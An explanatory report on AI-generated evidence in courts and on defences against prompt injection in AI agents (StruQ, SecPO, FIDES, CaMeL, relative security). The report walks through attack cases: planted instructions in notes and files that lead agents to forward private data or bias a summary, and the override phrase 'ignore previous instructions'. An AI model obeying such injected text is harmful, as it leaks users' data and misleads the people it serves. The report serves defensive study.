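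NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, tested whether three chatbots could tell that 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, were AI-generated. Sora puts a visible watermark on its videos, but free tools can remove it. The agenda book reports how often each chatbot failed.

| Chatbot | Watermark removed | Watermark visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
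| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

Without the watermark, Grok did barely better than a chatbot that called every video genuine, which would have failed 100% of the time. The test contained no genuine videos, so it can't show how often the chatbots would call a genuine video fake. It was also small, and general chatbots aren't forensic tools.

Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own image generator, probably because Google also puts an invisible mark in them. It recognised all five even after NewsGuard had removed the visible watermark. Like a camera's signature, the invisible mark verifies a picture's origin, but it identifies the picture as artificial. It doesn't help with pictures from generators that leave no mark.

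Specialised detectors can do well on laboratory test sets, but Daniel writes that their accuracy drops sharply on recordings that social media sites have compressed or that come from generators not covered in the detectors' training. He cites a report in which NIST, the American standards institute, concluded that no single method is reliable across different kinds of content.

A detector's score can also be misleading. An article from The Legal Intelligencer in the agenda book gives the example of a tool that reports an "86% likelihood" that a video is fake, without accounting for whether compression or odd lighting affected the result. The probability that a video is fake also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 86% is correct for a test set in which half the videos are fake. The score then favours a fake by 0.86 to 0.14, or about six to one. In a court where one video in 100 is fake,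 the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying them by six gives odds of about 6 to 99, or a probability of about 6%. The probability would be higher if the judge already had good reason to doubt the video.

### Why a missing signature proves little

Daniel points out that the vast majority of photographs people submit as evidence today have no provenance data. Distrusting anything unsigned would avoid the need for detection, but it would also mean distrusting most of these photographs.

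Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs are fake, that no fake has a valid signature, and that 2% of the genuine photographs do. The unsigned photographs then include all 10 fakes and about 970 genuine ones, so an unsigned photograph has a 1.02% chance of being fake, compared with 1% for the whole set. If 95% of genuine photographs had signatures, only about 50 of them would be unsigned, and the chance would rise to roughly 17%. About five in six unsigned photographs would still be genuine, and many of those would probably come from old phones or from apps that drop the signature.

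A missing signature means more when there is a specific reason to expect one. If a claimant says that he took a picture with a camera that signs every picture and that he sent the original file, he should be able to explain why it has no signature.

For unsigned files, Daniel recommends examining the device that made them. A phone stores a photograph among thousands of others, with file names in sequence, creation times and a record of which app made each file. A threatening message that exists as a screenshot but appears nowhere in the phone's message database or backups is probably fake. Daniel does such examinations for a living, so he has an interest in recommending them, but the reasoning is sound because a forger would have to fake many records that agree with each other. The method fails if the phone is lost, and many litigants can't afford it.

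### Who should have to prove that a video is genuine

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the committee's draft Rule 901(c), which would raise this standard in some cases. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the exhibit would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

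Suppose a judge thinks that a recording has a 40% chance of being real, and that a reasonable jury could find it genuine. The judge would admit the recording under the present rule, but would exclude it under the draft if the challenger had met the first requirement.

The main argument for shifting the burden is that deepfakes defeat the usual ways of authenticating a recording. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the defendant said that a recording of his phone call was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra objects that a good voice clone would fool that witness too. He also expects judges, who would see many disputed recordings, to become better than jurors at recognising fakes.

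The first step is meant to protect people with genuine evidence from unsupported accusations. In a Nevada case, a man who had sued a casino claimed that somebody had inserted fake speech into recordings of his encounter with its security staff. He pointed to a brief jolt in the footage. The court rejected the claim after receiving a sworn statement from the police and an expert's report from the casino, and watching the footage itself. If every such claim required this much work, people would have more reason to make them. Lawyers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get from general doubt about recordings.

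New York's highest court reached the opposite result in February 2026, holding by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled, and did not think it was enough that they showed the real furniture. The dissenters objected that there was no evidence of fabrication, and one cited the draft federal rule as a better approach. The case also shows that a higher standard can do harm, since excluding a genuine video could leave a child unprotected.

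Opponents of the draft say there is too little evidence of a problem. The courts' research centre surveyed federal trial judges, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. But that count would not include fakes that nobody challenged. Erica Yew, a California judge, thinks fake evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and knows of no central place where courts can report it. A narrow majority of the judges who had never encountered a challenge still wanted the rules amended.

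The Justice Department considers the existing rules adequate, since courts have dealt with edited photographs for years. It also predicts that judges won't make criminal defendants give advance notice of a deepfake claim. One committee member argued that the threat of prosecution already deters people from submitting fakes. Ed Cheng, a law professor, expects jurors to learn to trust recordings less. Capra replies that fakes could deceive many juries before that happens, and that general distrust wouldn't help a jury tell a fake video from a genuine one.

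A more basic problem is that the draft requires the victim of a fake to produce evidence that it is fake. If the fake is good enough, neither a detector nor a witness may be able to supply any. Schlegel, the Louisiana judge, imagines his wife cloning his voice to make a threatening message and using it to get a restraining order. He could swear he never said those words, but the draft doesn't make clear whether a sworn denial would be enough. Accepting one would let any liar pass the first step easily, while requiring more would leave the victims of the best fakes with no help from the rule.

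The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as the output of a face-recognition program. A party offering it without an expert would have to show that it meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports objections that the published version was too broad, because it might cover ordinary location data, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports supporters' reply that courts already accept AI output at face value. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft so that it ordinarily requires an expert, but didn't publish the new version for further comment.

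Neither rule is in force. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* notes that the committee also declined to publish Rule 901(c) in May. The committee heard from technical experts on both drafts on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes its members as apparently split on deepfakes. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Capra had calculated that even if publication were approved in May, no rule would take effect before December 2028, so a year's delay would presumably move that to December 2029.

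Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent proposals to the attorney general. Under the version the committee released for consultation, if the authenticity of AI-generated or AI-modified evidence were challenged, the party offering it would have to show that its value as proof exceeded the prejudice it might cause.

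## Systems that label each channel and limit what untrusted text can do

Most of the text that an AI agent reads is unsigned, and a signature wouldn't show that the author was honest. But the agent's designer usually knows which channel each piece of text came through. The system can record this information in a trust label that follows the data wherever it goes, and limit what text from an untrusted channel can do.

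Some developers train the model to respect the label. Others use ordinary software outside the model to enforce it, so the limit holds even when someone fools the model.

### Models trained to respect the label

StruQ, one of the earlier training methods, gives a model separate fields for the prompt and the data. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's request goes into the first field and the email or web page into the second, and that the software assembling the input prevents anything in the data from breaking out of its field. An ordinary model may still follow an instruction it finds in the data field, so StruQ also gives the model further training, called fine-tuning. Some of the training examples have an instruction planted in the data and are paired with a correct answer to the original request, which teaches the model to follow instructions only from the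 prompt field.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, tested StruQ on four small open models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests with injected instructions, the original Llama 3 8B followed the injected instruction in 55% of cases, and a fully fine-tuned StruQ version never did. On SEP, in which each example has its own injection, the rate fell from 74% to 0.4%. But the fine-tuning made the model's ordinary answers worse. A judge model rated the original model's answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's 34% of the time, and rated the StruQ version's answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's 28% of the time.

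The instruction hierarchy of Wallace and co-authors (2024) has several ranks instead of two fields. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text that a tool fetches. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflict. They reported that the trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds that weren't in its training. With this approach, the model can still follow helpful requests in documents, as in the GitLab example. However, it has to judge whether an instruction conflicts with what the user wants, and an attacker can try to make a harmful instruction look helpful.

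In *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) enforce a similar ranking with a filter that searches lower-ranking text for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" before it reaches the model. The filter stopped all 100 attacks in a test they wrote themselves, but they warn that such a small test doesn't guarantee robustness.

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than tests with fixed lists of attacks suggest. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and co-authors that bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its automated attacker less information, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini,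 but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

### SecPO and learnable delimiters

According to Chen and colleagues, the best-defended model before theirs was Meta-SecAlign. It learns from injected inputs, each paired with a good answer that does what the user asked and a bad one that does what the attacker asked. Fixed attacks rarely worked on it, but the strongest adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time.

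Chen and colleagues trace part of this weakness to the formula that the training minimises. Let D be the log-probability that the model in training gives to the good answer, minus the log-probability it gives to the bad one. Let R be the same difference for the original, undefended model. The loss is then

loss = −log σ(β × (D − R))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss becomes small once D is well above R. Meta-SecAlign calculates R from the injected input, which the original model tends to obey, so R is low and easy to beat. If β = 0.1, R = −50 and D = 10, the loss is only about 0.002, and training has almost nothing left to correct. SecPO calculates R from the same input without the injection, because a perfectly resistant model would respond as if the injection weren't there. If that makes R = 100, the same D gives a loss of 9, and the training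 continues to push the model away from the bad answer.

SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. Another model writes injections against the current version of the defended model and revises them based on how well they work. The defended model then trains on the best of 240 attempts.

The researchers applied both changes to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and tested it on AgentDojo. This widely used test gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, where some of what they read contains planted instructions. An attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate across three kinds of adaptive attack was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Nine tests of general ability, including science, mathematics and tool use, showed no noticeable loss.

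These results are good evidence that training can help against an attacker who keeps trying. But 8.8% is far too high if one success can empty a bank account. The method also depends on the labels being right. Chen and colleagues count an email from someone the user knows as trusted input, but that person may have pasted in a stranger's text or lost control of the account. They also assume that the attacker can't read the model's weights, even though they are publishing the weights. They argue that attacks built from the weights produce gibberish that a filter can easily catch.

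Zhao and colleagues keep the model's own parameters fixed and add four learnable delimiters, which mark the start and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent these delimiters inside the model, about 16,000 in Llama 3 8B. This takes much less computation than fine-tuning the whole model, but it still requires access to the model's internals.

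With the delimiters, none of the AlpacaFarm attacks worked on any of the four models, and about 2% of the SEP attacks did. The models' ordinary answers were about as good as before. When the researchers put all four delimiters at the start of the input to Llama 3.1 8B, 23% of the AlpacaFarm attacks succeeded. Moving the delimiters to the boundaries reduced this to 0.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who forges the delimiters, and the attacks succeeded at most 0.48% of the time. However, the training had included the same five kinds of forgery, so this result is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar attacks. They didn't test an attacker who keeps revising the text, the kind that defeated Meta-SecAlign.

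### Biba's rule and how labels combine

In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed that secure computers should prevent less trusted data from altering more trusted data. Enforcing this rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In the strict version, a program that handles trusted files can't read untrusted ones. In his looser version, the program may read anything, but its level of trust drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read.

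The looser version suits an AI agent, which has to read untrusted text to be useful. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the Microsoft system that uses this version to control where information may flow. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and trusted otherwise. Because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced a model's answer, the answer gets the combined label of everything the model was given.

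A label can also list the people who can edit or read the data. If Ana and Ben can edit a planning note, and Ben and Carla can edit a spreadsheet, a summary of both has three possible writers, since any of them could have influenced it. The summary could also reveal the contents of either source, so only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana and Ben may read the note, and Ben and Carla may read the spreadsheet, only Ben may read the summary.

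FIDES checks these labels before it runs a tool. It allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it was based entirely on trusted data. It sends information only to people who are allowed to read all of its sources. An email with instructions to forward the user's private messages might still lead the model to try, but the email makes the model's input untrusted, so FIDES blocks the model from sending anything.

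### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and co-authors (2025), keeps all untrusted text from the model that plans the work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Willison's idea of having one model plan and another, with no access to tools, read the untrusted text.

Suppose a user writes: "Send the budget draft to the address Priya gave in the meeting notes." The planning model sees this sentence and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program:

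```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What address did Priya give?", notes)
draft   = read_file("budget draft")
send_email(to=address, attachment=draft)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. On the second line, it gives the notes to the reading model, which returns an address. The software records that this address came from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes could have influenced it.

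If an attacker has added a request to the notes to send the payroll file as well, the reading model may follow it. But that model can only return text, and no line of the program sends the payroll file. The attacker can't add one, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the notes.

The attacker could instead replace Priya's address with his own. The program would then run as planned and send him the draft. To prevent this, the software checks the email against a policy before sending it. For example, the policy might require that the recipient be allowed to read the draft, which would block the email to the attacker.

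A policy like this one has gaps. If the attacker inserts the address of another employee who is allowed to read the draft, the policy lets it go to the wrong colleague. If Priya asked to have a copy sent to an outside accountant who isn't on the list, the policy blocks a legitimate request, and the user has to approve it or send the draft herself.

### Results on AgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how well fixing the plan in advance protects a system with no policies switched on. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents working under a coordinator and made 949 attack attempts on each model.

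| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to the two models that were easiest to fool. Few attacks on Flash Lite succeeded even without CaMeL, but the model may have been too weak to carry them out rather than cautious, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 may still need protection despite its attack success rate of zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt, and that larger tests with adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model.

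All the attacks that still worked exploited the way one agent passes work to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. One agent fetched the records, and the coordinator pasted a summary of them into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words and also emailed the summary to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the text lost its label when it passed between them. When the researchers made the agents pass such text in a separate field that the receiving planner can't see, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

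CaMeL makes agents complete fewer tasks, because the planning model must write its program before it sees what the tools return. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. The reduction may therefore shrink as models improve.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports less favourable results. On newly generated test cases, 2.5% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL and 17.5% without any defence, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which filters the text before the agent reads it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the set may contain only 40 cases, in which case one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against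 PromptArmor.

The planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text under a name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the text on without reading it. It can also read the text, but its own input then becomes untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

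| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against either agent once checks were on. FIDES's hidden text therefore helps by letting the agent do more work under the same rules. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, also raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

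The zero partly follows from how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face, so it has to work out who can write to each field. It might trust its staff calendar, for example, and forget that outsiders can send invitations that appear there.

The results for FIDES and CaMeL can't be ranked against each other, because the two studies used different models and arranged the tasks differently.

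### Labels that spread and plans that depend on what is read

Untrusted labels spread quickly because combining data can only lower its trust. If one document in ten is untrusted and an assistant consults 20 chosen at random, the chance that its answer still counts as trusted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the answer goes into the assistant's memory, every later task that uses the memory becomes untrusted. This can block much of an agent's work, as the ordinary agent's fall from 93.3% to 20% on the Slack tasks shows.

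Hiding untrusted text from the planner slows the spread of the untrusted label, but only if the planner doesn't read the hidden text or fetch data it doesn't need. In one task, the user had already named the Slack channel, but FIDES's planner requested a list of channels anyway, which made its input untrusted for no benefit.

Some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read something. If a user asks an agent to check her latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the next step depends on what strangers have written. FIDES can handle this by asking a separate model a yes-or-no question about the emails. The planner sees only the answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and names, and the software puts them in the calendar without showing them to the planner. An attacker can still get a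 false meeting added to the calendar, but can't turn the request into a bank transfer.

A request to do whatever a document says can't be reduced to a yes-or-no question. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, as intended. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend in some way on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

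These open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action instead of naming one. They add that people normally leave some details to an agent, since spelling out every step would defeat the purpose of having one. Labels therefore tend to block the requests that most need protection, including honest ones.

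Hiding text can also make an agent's decisions worse. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of the transaction because an attacker might have written it. GPT-4o received only details such as the amount, classified a large payment as suspicious, and changed the password. The test counted this as a success, but GPT-4o might have done the same for a large rent payment.

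### Users who approve everything

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. This restores much of the lost usefulness, but Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of approving requests. If an assistant asks five times a day and one request in 1,000 comes from an attack, the user will see a malicious request about once every 200 days. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, she may well approve the malicious one without reading it.

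Protection also depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol describes an agent that asks a user whether it may send one email. After she agrees, but before the agent sends the planned reply, the model obeys an instruction in a stranger's message and emails him private data. That email uses up her permission, so the software blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact text and recipient instead, the attacker can't get anything else sent. But she has to read every email before it goes out, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

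### Why a biased summary passes every check

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to summarise bids from three suppliers and send the summary to her manager. One supplier has hidden an instruction in his file for any model to leave out his rivals' lower prices. The planner, which receives only the buyer's request, writes a program that reads the three files, has the reading model summarise them and sends the summary to the manager.

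The reading model follows the hidden sentence and omits the prices. The software labels the summary as untrusted but still allows the email, because the buyer chose the recipient herself, the manager is allowed to read all three bids, and the policy permits untrusted text in the body of a message. Without that permission, the agent couldn't send summaries of outside documents. Each step was in the plan and no forbidden action took place, but the manager may now choose the wrong supplier.

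Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a similar example, in which an email makes the model write an empty summary. They mention a stricter policy that would allow only trusted text in the message, but it would also block every honest summary of the bids. When they reviewed AgentDojo's scoring by hand, they didn't count attacks that only changed some text as successes. This is reasonable for a test of forbidden actions, but a score of zero then doesn't rule out a biased summary. The guidance for Brazil's courts acknowledges the same limit for summaries of filings.

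A more careful plan could reduce the damage by having the reading model summarise each bid separately and the program join the three summaries without using another model. Each supplier could then distort only the summary of his own bid. This would work less well for a task that requires comparison, such as recommending a supplier, because a model would have to read all three summaries together.

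*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether an agent's behaviour fits the purpose it was deployed for, even when its permissions allow the action. The detector compares the behaviour with a written profile of the agent's purpose, tools and limits. In more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, it scored 0.949 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, compared with 0.843 without any information about the agent. It could catch a travel assistant that starts to analyse malware, but it would probably miss the biased summary, because summarising bids is what the buyer's agent is for.

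### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

A simple rule against leaks would forbid anything a stranger receives from depending on the user's private data. This is too strict for a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests, since its job is to tell people when the user is free. A designer could list the permitted disclosures instead, but would need a new list for each task.

Dongol's paper, published in November 2026, compares an AI agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same software checking its actions, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure relative to the reference agent if every leak it has would also occur in that one.

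Dongol defines a leak by comparing two runs in which the attacker sends the same messages and only the private data differs. If he sees different results, he can tell the two sets of data apart. The real agent passes if, whenever an attacker can tell two sets of data apart, he could also have done so by sending some message to the reference agent.

Suppose a stranger's email tells the calendar assistant to send the user's calendar, and the model obeys. Dongol's definition allows this, because the stranger could have got the same calendar with an ordinary meeting request. If the email also makes the assistant include a password reset code, this is a leak under the definition, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

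Dongol proves that one simple defence works for every plan of this kind. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. If the agent instead reads a stranger's email before locking its email tool, the model may obey the email before the lock takes effect. The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes only one tool call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the private data. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked them.

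Under the same approach, marking untrusted text doesn't protect the agent at all, because Dongol assumes the worst possible model, which may treat any marked passage as an order. A real model trained with StruQ or SecPO behaves much better than that, but the evidence for its security comes from tests rather than a proof.

Dongol also examined small agents with labels like CaMeL's. One was secure however the reading model behaved, but only because the software also blocked honest replies. Another sent the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the reading model's answer, and an injection could make that answer depend on the user's private notes. Neither number is private, so both passed the label check, but the choice between them revealed something about the notes. Dongol leaves CaMeL's stricter mode, which is meant to prevent this, for later work. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES has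 the same gap, because it controls where data goes but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

The definition can be too lenient. Suppose a service lets a stranger guess a secret number once and reports whether the guess was right. An honest run reveals only a yes or a no, but an injection that reveals the whole number still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, guessing one of them would tell them apart. Dongol therefore gives a stricter version, in which the message to the reference agent can't depend on the secret. Under this version, the injection counts as a leak.

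Relative security also doesn't measure whether an agent is useful, since software that blocks every action passes easily. It covers only leaks, so it would not detect a biased summary or an injection that makes an agent delete files. And it applies only to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, which excludes agents like OpenClaw that choose each step after reading the result of the last one.
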